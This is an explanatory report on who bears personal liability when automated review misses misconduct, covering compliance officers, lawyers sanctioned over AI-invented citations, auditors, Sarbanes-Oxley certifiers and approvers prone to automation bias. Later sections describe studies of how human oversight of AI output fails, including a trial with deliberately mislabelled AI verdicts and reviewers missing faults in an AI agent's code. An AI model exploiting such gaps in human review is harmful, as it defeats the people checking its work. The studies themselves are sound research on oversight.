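Abarca managed the relationship with SABIS and was responsible for designing and running the whole programme. He had already played a key part in postponing the move once, from November 2017, so he could have argued for another delay.

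The PRA's criticisms imply what would have been enough. Abarca should have had TSB formally reassess SABIS after the early problems, and asked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' confirmations critically or merely collected them. He should also have asked for an updated letter, because SABIS finished the remaining tests on April 17, the day before the board decided to go ahead. None of these steps required him to find the software faults himself.

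It is unclear whether better questions would have prevented the failure, which came largely from errors in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA concluded only that Abarca's failings contributed to it and that his conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and cut it to £81,620 because he settled early.

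A bank's head of financial crime would be in much the same position if they told the board that new software is ready to detect money laundering, based on a vendor's letter saying that it will be ready. The PRA also said that a well-drafted contract is not enough, because the bank's actual supervision has to "live up to the intent of the contract".

### Michael LaFontaine and the alert cap

U.S. Bank used software to look for suspicious transactions, but for at least five years it capped the number of alerts so that staff could keep up. In 2018 it agreed to pay several US authorities a combined $613 million for this and other failings. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020) describes the $450,000 penalty that FinCEN then imposed on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer.

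A cap on alerts is cruder than a fixed score threshold. If a bank examines only the 5,000 highest-scoring transactions each month, the score needed to trigger an alert rises whenever suspicious activity increases. An increase in fraud therefore produces no extra alerts, and analysts miss some transactions they would have reviewed in a quiet month.

LaFontaine knew of concerns about the caps and staffing. Two subordinates told him they thought the caps made the system inadequate. Staff warned in memos that the team was "stretched dangerously thin" as suspicious activity reports and police inquiries increased. The OCC told the bank several times that setting caps to match its staffing could lead to enforcement action, and FinCEN had already publicly penalised other banks for doing so.

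According to its 2018 settlement with federal prosecutors, U.S. Bank tested samples of transactions just below the alert limits. In the year to November 2011, between 30% and 80% of the transactions it examined led to suspicious activity reports. The bank responded by stopping the tests. Merrill Lynch later had a similar warning from its own internal analyses.

LaFontaine was senior to the people who ran the monitoring programme, and he could ask for a bigger budget and take the matter to the bank's leadership. He therefore could not treat the number of staff as fixed in the way a team leader might.

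FinCEN's complaint was that he "failed to take sufficient action", so an officer who tried and failed could escape liability. Raising the caps and hiring enough analysts would clearly have been enough. If the bank had refused to pay for this, a written warning to the board with the test results and an estimate of the missing reports would probably have protected him, since it is hard to call an officer reckless when he has done all he can to raise the problem.

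Some specialists doubted that the penalty was lawful. ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, reported a view that only a bank's board and its designated anti-money-laundering officer are accountable for gaps in the bank's anti-money-laundering programme. A court had already considered a related argument in the case of Thomas Haider.

### Thomas Haider and the Canadian outlets

MoneyGram transfers money between thousands of outlets, many of them shops run by agents. Haider was its chief compliance officer from 2003 to May 2008. During that time, fraudsters tricked people into sending them money, and some outlets took part in the schemes.

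In April 2007 MoneyGram's fraud department gave Haider and other managers spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets. Over six months those outlets accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on MoneyGram transfers to Canada. All 49 showed features that Haider himself regarded as strong signs of complicity. James Ugoh owned or ran four of them, which had drawn 150 fraud reports and cost customers more than $300,000. He later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes.

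*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, records Haider's admission that he had the final authority to close outlets over fraud. The fraud department recommended closing the 49 outlets, but the sales department resisted, and Haider left most of the 49 open. By March 2007 he had also received a draft policy for disciplining or closing high-risk outlets, but the company did not adopt it while he was there, again because sales staff objected.

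Haider could have fixed the most obvious failing by closing the outlets, but he also needed to change how information was shared. He had structured the programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not see the fraud department's figures for each outlet. As a result, many outlets with far more than their share of complaints never appeared in a report.

MoneyGram's detection worked well enough here, and the data were in a spreadsheet. A company with modern software could repeat the mistake by putting customer complaints in one tool and payments in another, and giving its analysts access only to the payments tool.

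Haider argued that the Bank Secrecy Act makes the company responsible for its anti-money-laundering programme and does not allow penalties against individuals when the programme fails. Thomson Reuters reports that Judge David Doty disagreed because the Act allows penalties against partners, directors, officers and employees. That is one trial judge's view, but it also weakens the doubts about LaFontaine's penalty. FinCEN first sought $1 million from Haider. He settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from similar jobs, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office* (2017).

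In the two American cases, the government had to show at least recklessness, whereas Abarca was fined for what amounted to carelessness. An American bank officer who trusted a supplier's letter as Abarca did would have had a good chance of avoiding a penalty under the Act.

### The case against personal liability

Many compliance officers think that regulators are punishing the wrong people. Their best-developed argument is in the New York City Bar Association's *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2021), which the Bar's compliance committee wrote with three industry groups. The Bar points out that compliance officers are held responsible for whether other people follow the law, but aren't given control over those people. No rule guarantees compliance officers a minimum budget, and employers see the department as a cost. NSCP (2023), a society of compliance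 professionals, reports from its own surveys that seeing compliance as a cost is still common in many firms.

The Bar therefore argues that penalties do little to deter bad compliance work, because much of it results from constraints the officer did not choose. Penalties may even increase violations. Able people can move to consulting, legal advice or deal-making, where the personal risk is lower. Those who stay may avoid getting deeply involved in the business, which is how they would learn about misconduct.

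The Bar wants the SEC to apply a "slightly higher standard" to compliance officers than to firms and businesspeople, though not to give them immunity, and proposes non-binding factors for the SEC to consider. The largest group concerns what the SEC calls "wholesale failures", where an officer neglected the job but neither joined in the misconduct nor obstructed investigators. Before bringing such a charge, the Bar says, the SEC should ask whether the officer failed to make a good-faith effort, whether the failure concerned a central part of the compliance programme, and whether it lasted or the officer had several chances to fix it. The SEC should also ask whether the officer broke a specific obligation on which guidance existed, and whether anything made the conduct worse, such as an earlier warning from the SEC.

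Three further factors would count in the officer's favour: a lack of resources or authority, voluntary disclosure and cooperation, and a good-faith attempt to put proper policies in place. The Bar thinks the SEC already considers some of these factors informally. It cites a 2018 case against Pennant Management, in which the SEC did not charge a compliance officer who had faced such obstacles.

Regulators reply that they charge few compliance officers and only for serious failings. The SEC has said that it should not second-guess judgments that officers make in good faith "after reasonable inquiry and analysis". When Haider settled, FinCEN's acting director, Jamal El-Hindi, argued that holding him accountable protected the reputations of thousands of better officers. El-Hindi also promised that the public record would always show why FinCEN had acted against an individual. Hester Peirce, then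 an SEC commissioner, was more sympathetic to the critics. She had called for a framework of this kind in 2020, but the SEC does not appear to have adopted one.

The Bar's claim about deterrence is plausible, but the Bar gives no figures on how many officers have left the profession or become more cautious. Its account of powerless officers also fits the best-known cases poorly. The framework does not cover officers at banks or money transmitters, but if it did, it would probably not have protected LaFontaine or Haider. Both had repeated warnings about a central part of the programme, and Haider had the authority to act on them. LaFontaine could have pointed to the shortage of staff, but pressing for more staff was part of his job.

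The argument is stronger for people lower down. Osier's compliance manager had no say in the tool or its threshold, which the chief executive had chosen. A regulator who punished her for the 37 invoices that raised no alert would be punishing her for the chief executive's decisions. The one alert she closed is different, because she could have telephoned the supplier.

One of the Bar's examples is Thaddeus North, a compliance officer at a brokerage who faced discipline largely for failing to review electronic messages properly. The Bar accepts that officers must do this work but thinks it is not central enough to justify personal liability without some additional reason. But scanning messages is an obvious use for monitoring software, and in many firms it may be the main way of catching a dishonest broker. If regulators treated message review as peripheral, the officer in charge would have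 less reason to find out whether the software works.

The SEC may bring fewer marginal cases for now. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has promised a "back to basics" approach to enforcement, though Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's “Back to Basics” Era*, warns brokers not to assume that regulators' priorities have changed. A compliance officer without a budget can best protect themselves by describing the problem in writing to someone who has one, with an estimate of what the software is missing. LaFontaine's staff wrote similar memos, and FinCEN used them as evidence against him.

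## Lawyers, auditors and executives who sign

Lawyers, auditors and company executives sign statements that courts and investors rely on. They therefore answer for what they said as well as for what they failed to do, whereas compliance officers mostly answer for failures to act. If a signed statement proves false and automated review raised no alert, the signer's responsibility depends on what they promised by signing.

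### What a lawyer certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion in US federal courts. A lawyer who presents one certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The certification covers only what the lawyer knows and believes after a reasonable inquiry. The US Supreme Court applied an objective test in *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), a case about a client who had signed court papers, so a signer can break the rule even while honestly believing that the paper is sound.

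In 1989 the Court decided in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment* that judges could penalise only the individual who signed, not the firm. The rule's drafters reversed that in 1993. The current text, which Crushendo's *Rule 11* reproduces, makes a firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees unless the circumstances are exceptional.

Courts have had to apply this duty to briefs citing cases that language models invented. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Deflection in the Face of AI Hallucinations Ends in Rule 11 Sanctions* describes a lawyer who asked her daughter, who was neither a lawyer nor a paralegal, to draft a brief. Of the 24 cases it cited, 17 did not exist, did not support the argument or were misquoted. The judge thought AI was the most likely explanation but did not need to decide whether it was, because the lawyer was at fault for signing the brief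 without making sure it was accurate.

A partial check of citations may not be enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) quotes lawyers who had looked up their cases in LexisNexis, a legal database, and confirmed that they were real and relevant. Nobody had compared the quotations with the opinions word for word. A program that confirms only that cases exist would also leave the quotations unchecked.

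### Supervisors who did not read the brief

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. Rule 5.1 requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. Direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers they supervise comply. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for help from non-lawyers. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" in that rule's title to "assistance", and the official comments now cover outside services as well as staff.

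Supervisors are responsible for someone else's violation only if they ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. But supervisors who never made reasonable efforts to prevent violations have committed a separate violation, even if they didn't know about the other person's.

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI. The committee expects managers to set clear policies and supervisors to make sure staff follow them. White & Case's *Verify, Guide, Train* (2026) quotes the opinion's advice that before submitting AI output to a court, lawyers must review it, check its citations, and correct errors of fact and law.

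Lenden Webb owned a small California firm that represented a man suing his former employer, the software company Workday. Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer he supervised, used an AI research tool and then signed a brief that cited a non-existent case. Webb's name was also in the signature block, but he had not drafted, read or checked the brief. He told the court that he had trained Cervantes and worked with her for seven years. He had read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy, but the vendor's sales representative had told him there was "no way" the tool could invent citations.

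The court sanctioned Cervantes in an earlier order in *Hill v. Workday* (2025). In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California fined Webb $1,001, which he had to pay himself, not through the firm. It also ordered him to take four hours of training and circulate the ruling to his staff. Magistrate Judge Kang wrote that the duty to check court papers is "nondelegable to other attorneys or to technology". Kang could not use Rule 11, which exempts discovery motions such as this one, so he relied on the court's inherent authority and on local rules that incorporate California's version of Rule 5.1.

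Webb had since bought a citation-checking program and told staff to read every case they cited. Kang gave him credit for this but noticed that none of the new procedures required Webb himself to check anything. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) described the case as apparently rare because the court had punished Webb mainly for poor supervision.

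Kang drew on two decisions from 2025. In one, *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, a federal court in Oklahoma sanctioned three supervising lawyers who had not read the pleadings and whose firm had no AI policy. The court examined the firm's culture as well as the drafter's conduct, and said that a firm's lack of a policy "does not immunize it; it implicates it".

The firm in *Johnson v. Dunn* did have a policy. ICLR's *The AI Accountability Reckoning* identifies it as Butler Snow, a large American firm. William Lunsford, a partner and practice group leader, had not checked the citations in two motions that carried his name. Judge Manasco thought a fine would be too lenient, so she publicly reprimanded Lunsford and two colleagues, removed them from the case, and made them send her order to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their other cases. She did not sanction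 Butler Snow because it had made reasonable efforts, including its policy, to prevent such errors.

### Must everyone on the brief check everything?

Kang wrote that a supervising lawyer should, at a minimum, read all pleadings and check their citations. Other judges expect less. ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations* reports that in a September 2026 order, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals said every lawyer at the firm who signed the brief "bears some responsibility". Senior Judge Glickman agreed but did not think each of them must check every citation. He would normally leave that to the main drafter, or to whoever drafted the relevant part. Supervisors might still be held responsible for neglecting training and oversight.

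Glickman's example was a criminal appeal brief that lists the trial prosecutors, a section chief and the US attorney. They could not realistically check every brief bearing their names. His approach seems more workable for a large office, while Kang's suits a small firm whose owner can read what it files. Under either approach, at least one identifiable lawyer has to open each cited case.

Courts also differ in how they treat local counsel, who help out-of-town lawyers appear in a court. The *Mattox* court admonished one for lending his name to pleadings that did not deserve it. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility.

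Clients can suffer too. The D.C. court struck out the whole brief, leaving Deutsche Bank, the trustee of a mortgage trust, without a written defence of its foreclosure judgment. National Mortgage Professional's *AI Errors Leave Mortgage Trustee Without Brief In Foreclosure Appeal* notes that the court did not accuse the bank of misconduct.

### Two English cases

In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in England considered a homelessness claim in which Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, had cited five non-existent cases. The court thought she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it.

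Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre that had hired Forey, said it was not the centre's practice to check barristers' citations. The council's solicitor wrote to him that the cases Forey had cited could not be found, then wrote again to say that they did not exist. Amadigwe approved a reply Forey had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The High Court referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority to consider how he had responded to the letters and how he had satisfied himself that Forey was competent. The court cleared Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal who had passed everything to Amadigwe or Forey and followed instructions.

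The same judgment dealt with a solicitor who had relied on his client's own AI research. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one fake decision was attributed to the judge hearing the matter. The High Court said that lawyers who rely on AI research have the same responsibility as those who rely on a trainee's work. It also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask whether they had.

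In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), two layers of review failed at Pinsent Masons, a large firm with a written policy that staff must check AI output. A judge had asked what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI program, which invented the text of an insolvency rule. Its answers repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website. That would have taken minutes, but the junior apparently never did it.

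Steven Cottee, the responsible partner, accepted the quotation as genuine and wrote that the letter looked "good to go". Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, then gave it only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it. Neither knew that the junior had used AI. When the judge pointed out that the quoted words appeared nowhere in the insolvency rules, the firm sent a second misleading letter, which Poulton approved. That letter was also drafted with AI and described the invented text as a summary.

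The judge publicly admonished Cottee, Poulton and the firm, which had already reported itself to the SRA. He accepted that the two supervisors had not meant to mislead him, and noted that carelessness is not enough for contempt of court. He might have taken no further action if the firm had admitted the truth and apologised after his first complaint.

American courts have imposed harsher penalties. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a Mississippi judge who removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed invented citations, and barred two of them from the district for two years. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer, partly for being dishonest about four invented cases and partly for neglecting clients.

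### When a sample is enough

These rulings do not mean that an overseer must personally examine every payment that software has passed. A brief might cite thirty cases, and a lawyer can look up each one in minutes, but monitoring software may examine millions of payments. An invented citation also appears in the brief, where anyone can check it, whereas software that misses misconduct gives the reviewer nothing to look at.

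Opinion 512 allows less checking for bulk work. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed that the summaries were accurate. Courts have also accepted software-assisted review of documents in litigation. Bulk review is a better model for monitoring software than the citation cases. But lawyers still need their own evidence that the tool works, and Webb's sales representative did not provide any.

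### Why auditors test the data and the tool

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to influence people who use the accounts. In the UK, the partner in charge signs in their own name on the firm's behalf. In the US, the firm signs, but a public filing names the partner. Under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, that partner is responsible for the whole audit and for supervising the staff. Assistants can do most of the work, and the partner can supervise low-risk parts more lightly.

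Auditors have long relied on samples. Software now lets them scan everything, for example by searching two million accounting entries for any made at a weekend or for an amount just below an approval limit. This is more reliable than checking sixty entries by hand only if the data are complete and the program works.

For each account, the auditor can test completeness with a simple sum:

*opening balance + increases − decreases = closing balance*

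If the file omits a subsidiary's December entries, the two sides will normally differ. But a sham invoice that a clerk has entered correctly will not make them differ, because it appears in both the entries and the closing balance. To find it, the auditor needs evidence from outside the company's records, such as the phone call that exposed Osier's sham supplier.

The auditor can test the program by adding entries it should flag, or by repeating part of the analysis with different software. Without these checks, a mistake in one filter could remove the same kind of entry from every audit where the firm uses the program.

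The PCAOB's 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. They neither require nor forbid its use. If a company gives its auditor electronic information it received from outside sources, such as bank data, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either the information or the controls over it. When auditors use set criteria to select items for investigation, they must consider whether those items indicate misstatements or weak controls. An auditor who narrowed the criteria just to shorten the list would have trouble defending that choice.

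Under an older PCAOB rule, auditors cannot project the results of testing specially selected items to the items they didn't test. If a program flags 900 of the two million entries and all 900 turn out to be legitimate, the auditor has learned little about the other 1,999,100.

British auditing standards list automation bias as a threat to an auditor's judgement. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published its first guidance on using AI in audits, along with a review of how six large firms approve automated tools. The FRC found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A firm without evidence of those effects would struggle to prove that it was reasonable to rely on a tool that missed a fraud, though the finding does not show that any audit was bad.

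### An auditor's duty to look for fraud

An audit is not a fraud investigation, but American and British standards both require auditors to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Auditors must assess where fraud is likely, normally presume a risk of fraud in how revenue is reported, and test accounting entries for signs that managers have overridden the controls.

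Colonial Bank, in Alabama, collapsed in 2009 after a mortgage company sold it loans that did not exist or already belonged to others. In 2017 a federal judge found that the bank's auditor, PwC, had been negligent because it had not designed its audits to detect fraud. She criticized the firm for not inspecting the documents behind the loans. She later awarded $625 million in damages, and PwC settled for $335 million.

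An auditor whose program missed a similar fraud would have a partial defence. It would help to show that the program was suitable, the data were complete and staff had followed up what it flagged. But if the loans were a large and risky part of the business, somebody should still have looked at a sample of the loan documents.

Regulators can also penalize the individual partner severely. In 2023, the FRC fined KPMG £21 million for its audits of Carillion, a construction company that had collapsed. It fined the partner in charge £350,000 and excluded him from the accountancy profession for ten years.

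### What executives certify under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. Under section 302, they state that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated how well those controls work. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in them.

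When a tool finds nothing, that supports the executives' claim that they knew of no falsehood. But if the tool is an important control and nobody tested it, the lack of testing undermines their claim to have evaluated the controls. In 2014 the SEC charged the chief executive of QSGI, a computer-equipment company, with misrepresenting its controls. It alleged that he had signed a report saying he had taken part in evaluating them when he had not.

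Section 906 adds a shorter certificate, which states that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who signs it knowing that this is untrue commits a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the executive also acted wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. Carelessness, such as simply trusting untested software, is not enough for a conviction. But under general principles of American criminal law, an executive who believed that a report was probably false and deliberately avoided finding out could be treated as having known.

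An executive's knowledge of a fraud is hard to prove, even when the fraud is huge. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and prosecutors used their evidence to argue that he had directed a $2.7 billion fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof for civil cases, ordered him to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion.

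A false certificate does not by itself prove fraud in civil cases either. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that it helps to prove fraud only if the signer was severely reckless, for example by ignoring glaring irregularities or other warning signs. However, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, section 304 requires the two officers to repay bonuses and profits on share sales from the year after those accounts were first published. Another appeals court confirmed in 2016 that this applies even if the misconduct was not theirs.

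### Certificates beneath the certificate

Many large companies ask division heads and finance managers to sign internal certificates before the top two officers sign theirs. The Act does not require these sub-certificates, but they help an executive show that he or she asked the people closest to the accounts.

Sub-certificates can also give an executive the knowledge that a prosecutor needs to prove. If a division head writes in one that the invoice-checking software has not worked since March, a finance chief who reads it and signs anyway can no longer claim ignorance. The memos that LaFontaine's staff wrote at U.S. Bank had a similar effect.

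More signatures do not necessarily mean more checking. If forty divisions certify that they found no irregular payments, but all rely on the same program, the finance chief has only one source of evidence, and a fault in the program could make every certificate wrong. Cottee and Poulton made a comparable mistake with just two reviewers. The finance chief would learn more from one independent test of the program than from forty more signatures.

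### The three signatures compared

Suppose a listed company's monitoring software passes a sham supplier's invoices. The company's lawyer then states in a court filing that the company has found no irregular payments, its auditor approves the accounts, and its finance chief certifies them.

The lawyer has the simplest defence if the filing claimed no more than the software could support and the lawyer had asked what the software covered. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry into the facts, not a new investigation of every invoice. The auditor needs a record of testing both the data and the program. A finance chief who did not know of the fraud is unlikely to be prosecuted, but may have to explain to the SEC why the company called its controls effective.

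| Signer | Must do personally | May sample or delegate | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Ensure that cited cases exist and support the argument; judges disagree on how much a supervisor must check | Bulk document work, after testing the tool | Fine, removal from the case, suspension; carelessness can be enough |
| Audit partner | Supervise the audit and judge whether the evidence is sufficient | Most testing of transactions | Fine, exclusion from the profession; the firm may owe damages for negligence |
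| Chief executive or finance chief | Read the report, take responsibility for evaluating the controls, disclose known fraud and serious weaknesses | Detailed tests of the controls | SEC penalties, repayment of bonuses even without fault; prison only for knowing falsehood |

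## Staff who approve what a machine has reviewed

A finance chief signs a certificate four times a year, while a junior approver may click a button hundreds of times a day to close alerts or confirm that software was right to let something through. The legal standard for approvers is often what a competent person in the same job would have done, so it matters how well competent people do this job.

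### Following the machine's verdict

A 2023 study by Wang and colleagues produced a much-quoted figure on automation bias. Forty clinicians each read 200 knee MRI scans twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. They made about 290 errors when they had the AI diagnosis. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had followed a wrong AI diagnosis on a scan they read correctly without it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the study as evidence that human oversight can fail.

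That percentage is less bad than it sounds, because the AI also corrected 833 mistakes and average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. When the AI was wrong and clinicians had been right without it, they followed it about a quarter of the time. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, so an employer cannot detect automation bias by asking staff whether they have it.

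Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, studied work much closer to monitoring for misconduct. Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's AI tool for sorting emails that employees have reported as possible scams. He gave 167 professional security analysts 25 emails each. One group of 56 saw the AI's verdict and its reasons, while a control group of 52 worked without AI. Each queue included one malicious email that Bono had falsely labelled harmless and one harmless email he had falsely labelled malicious, with plausible reasons attached, but the control group did not see these labels.

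| AI verdict | What the table counts | Analysts shown the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | Analyst called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | Analyst called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrongly | Analyst called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Analysts spent longer on malicious emails than the control group did, and they did not simply accept the AI's accusations. When the AI wrongly called an email malicious, they made the same mistake about as often as the control group, which saw only the email. But when the AI wrongly called an email harmless, they missed the danger almost three times as often as the control group. They had some excuse, because Bono had told them that "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and trusting those verdicts also helped them avoid many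 false alarms.

Only the last row matters for missed misconduct. People seem to review a machine's alerts fairly independently, but when Osier's compliance manager approved her weekly report, she was mostly confirming items the machine had cleared.

Bono concludes that companies should let the software close the emails it classifies as harmless and stop asking people to check them. That would save a lot of time. It would also make responsibility clearer, since no approver could have wrongly passed an email that only the software reviewed. If the software missed misconduct, the people who chose it and its threshold would have to explain why.

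Trials with doctors also report large effects, though most compare wrong AI advice with correct advice, not with no advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, had 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnose six written cases. Those who received correct advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Some of that gap comes from losing good advice, but the training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice.

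Inexperienced staff may be more affected by a machine's errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that trainee radiologists chose the right next step for 84.0% of patients when the AI's estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong, with the largest drop among the newest trainees. In Bono's trial, however, the least experienced analysts found more of the malicious emails than their seniors did, probably because juniors sort reported emails every day.

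Some researchers think experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks like their real work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The criticism is fair for the older evidence, but Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task, and they still deferred to the AI's clearances even though their pay depended on accuracy.

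### Why rare misconduct gets through

People miss rare things even without misleading output from a machine. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancer, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. They missed a far smaller share when cancer was common. In the earlier banking example, between 7% and 11% of alerts were illicit, so analysts there would be looking for something about as rare.

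Adding reviewers made this worse. If each reviewer independently catches a case with probability *p*, the chance that at least two out of three catch it is:

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

If three reviewers each catch less than half of cases, and do so independently, a majority vote catches fewer cases than one reviewer would alone. Three who each catch 40% would catch only 35% by majority vote. An employer could instead escalate an item if any reviewer objects, which would catch 78% but produce more false alarms. Real reviewers tend to miss the same cases, so the gain would probably be smaller.

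Checking items that the software has already cleared is harder still. In the banking example, about one in 5,000 transactions below the lower threshold was illicit. A clerk who checked 200 of them a day would see an illicit one about every five weeks, and would find that the machine was right about all the rest.

Misconduct is also designed to look ordinary. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote computer programs. Participants readily noticed a fault that made the program's tests fail. They often missed faults that the tests didn't catch, yet felt highly confident. Some checked the work, but their checks were too general to expose the fault. A neat invoice from a sham supplier resembles a fault that the tests don't catch.

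The effort needed to reject a machine's output also affects reviewers' decisions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants rejected fewer wrong figures if they then had to supply the right one. The effect was small, and they also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not suffer overall. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Many employers build the same imbalance into monitoring by requiring a written explanation to escalate an alert but only a click to close it.

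The kind of error made a bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or altered figures, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. Similarly, an approver may notice a repeated invoice number but never check whether the supplier exists.

Repeated approvals become a habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, named "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Managers may not notice this fatigue, because a tired approver still clears the queue on time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become a formality long before any failure gets through.

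Employers can do something about this. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a website where users label medical images. One image in five showed cancer, but the researchers varied how common cancer was among the images that came with feedback. When half of those images showed cancer, people missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. A bank could mix known frauds into an approver's queue and tell the approver afterwards which ones they missed. The bank would then also know what share of fraud its approvers catch.

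*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating staff between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. It also advises against letting people approve output they benefit from, which would rule out a relationship manager clearing alerts on a valued customer.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's use, the human nearest the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

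The best-known example is the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been streaming a television show on a phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked what the drivers were doing.

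In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge" and argues that people who passively watch a reliable machine inevitably disengage.

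Elish's argument fits this case only partly. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact, so Vasquez had some power to prevent the death. Watching a television show is also worse than daydreaming. But Uber had made inattention more likely and removed two of the safeguards against it, and prosecutors charged only the driver.

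The argument works better for an approver who never had a real chance to catch the problem, such as Osier's compliance manager with the 37 invoices that raised no alert. A harder case lies in between, when an approver looks at an item that the software has wrongly cleared and misses the problem. If 46% of professional analysts miss such items, a regulator will struggle to show that a competent person would have caught this one. The same figure counts against the employer, because an executive who knows it can hardly present the approver's sign-off as a reliable check.

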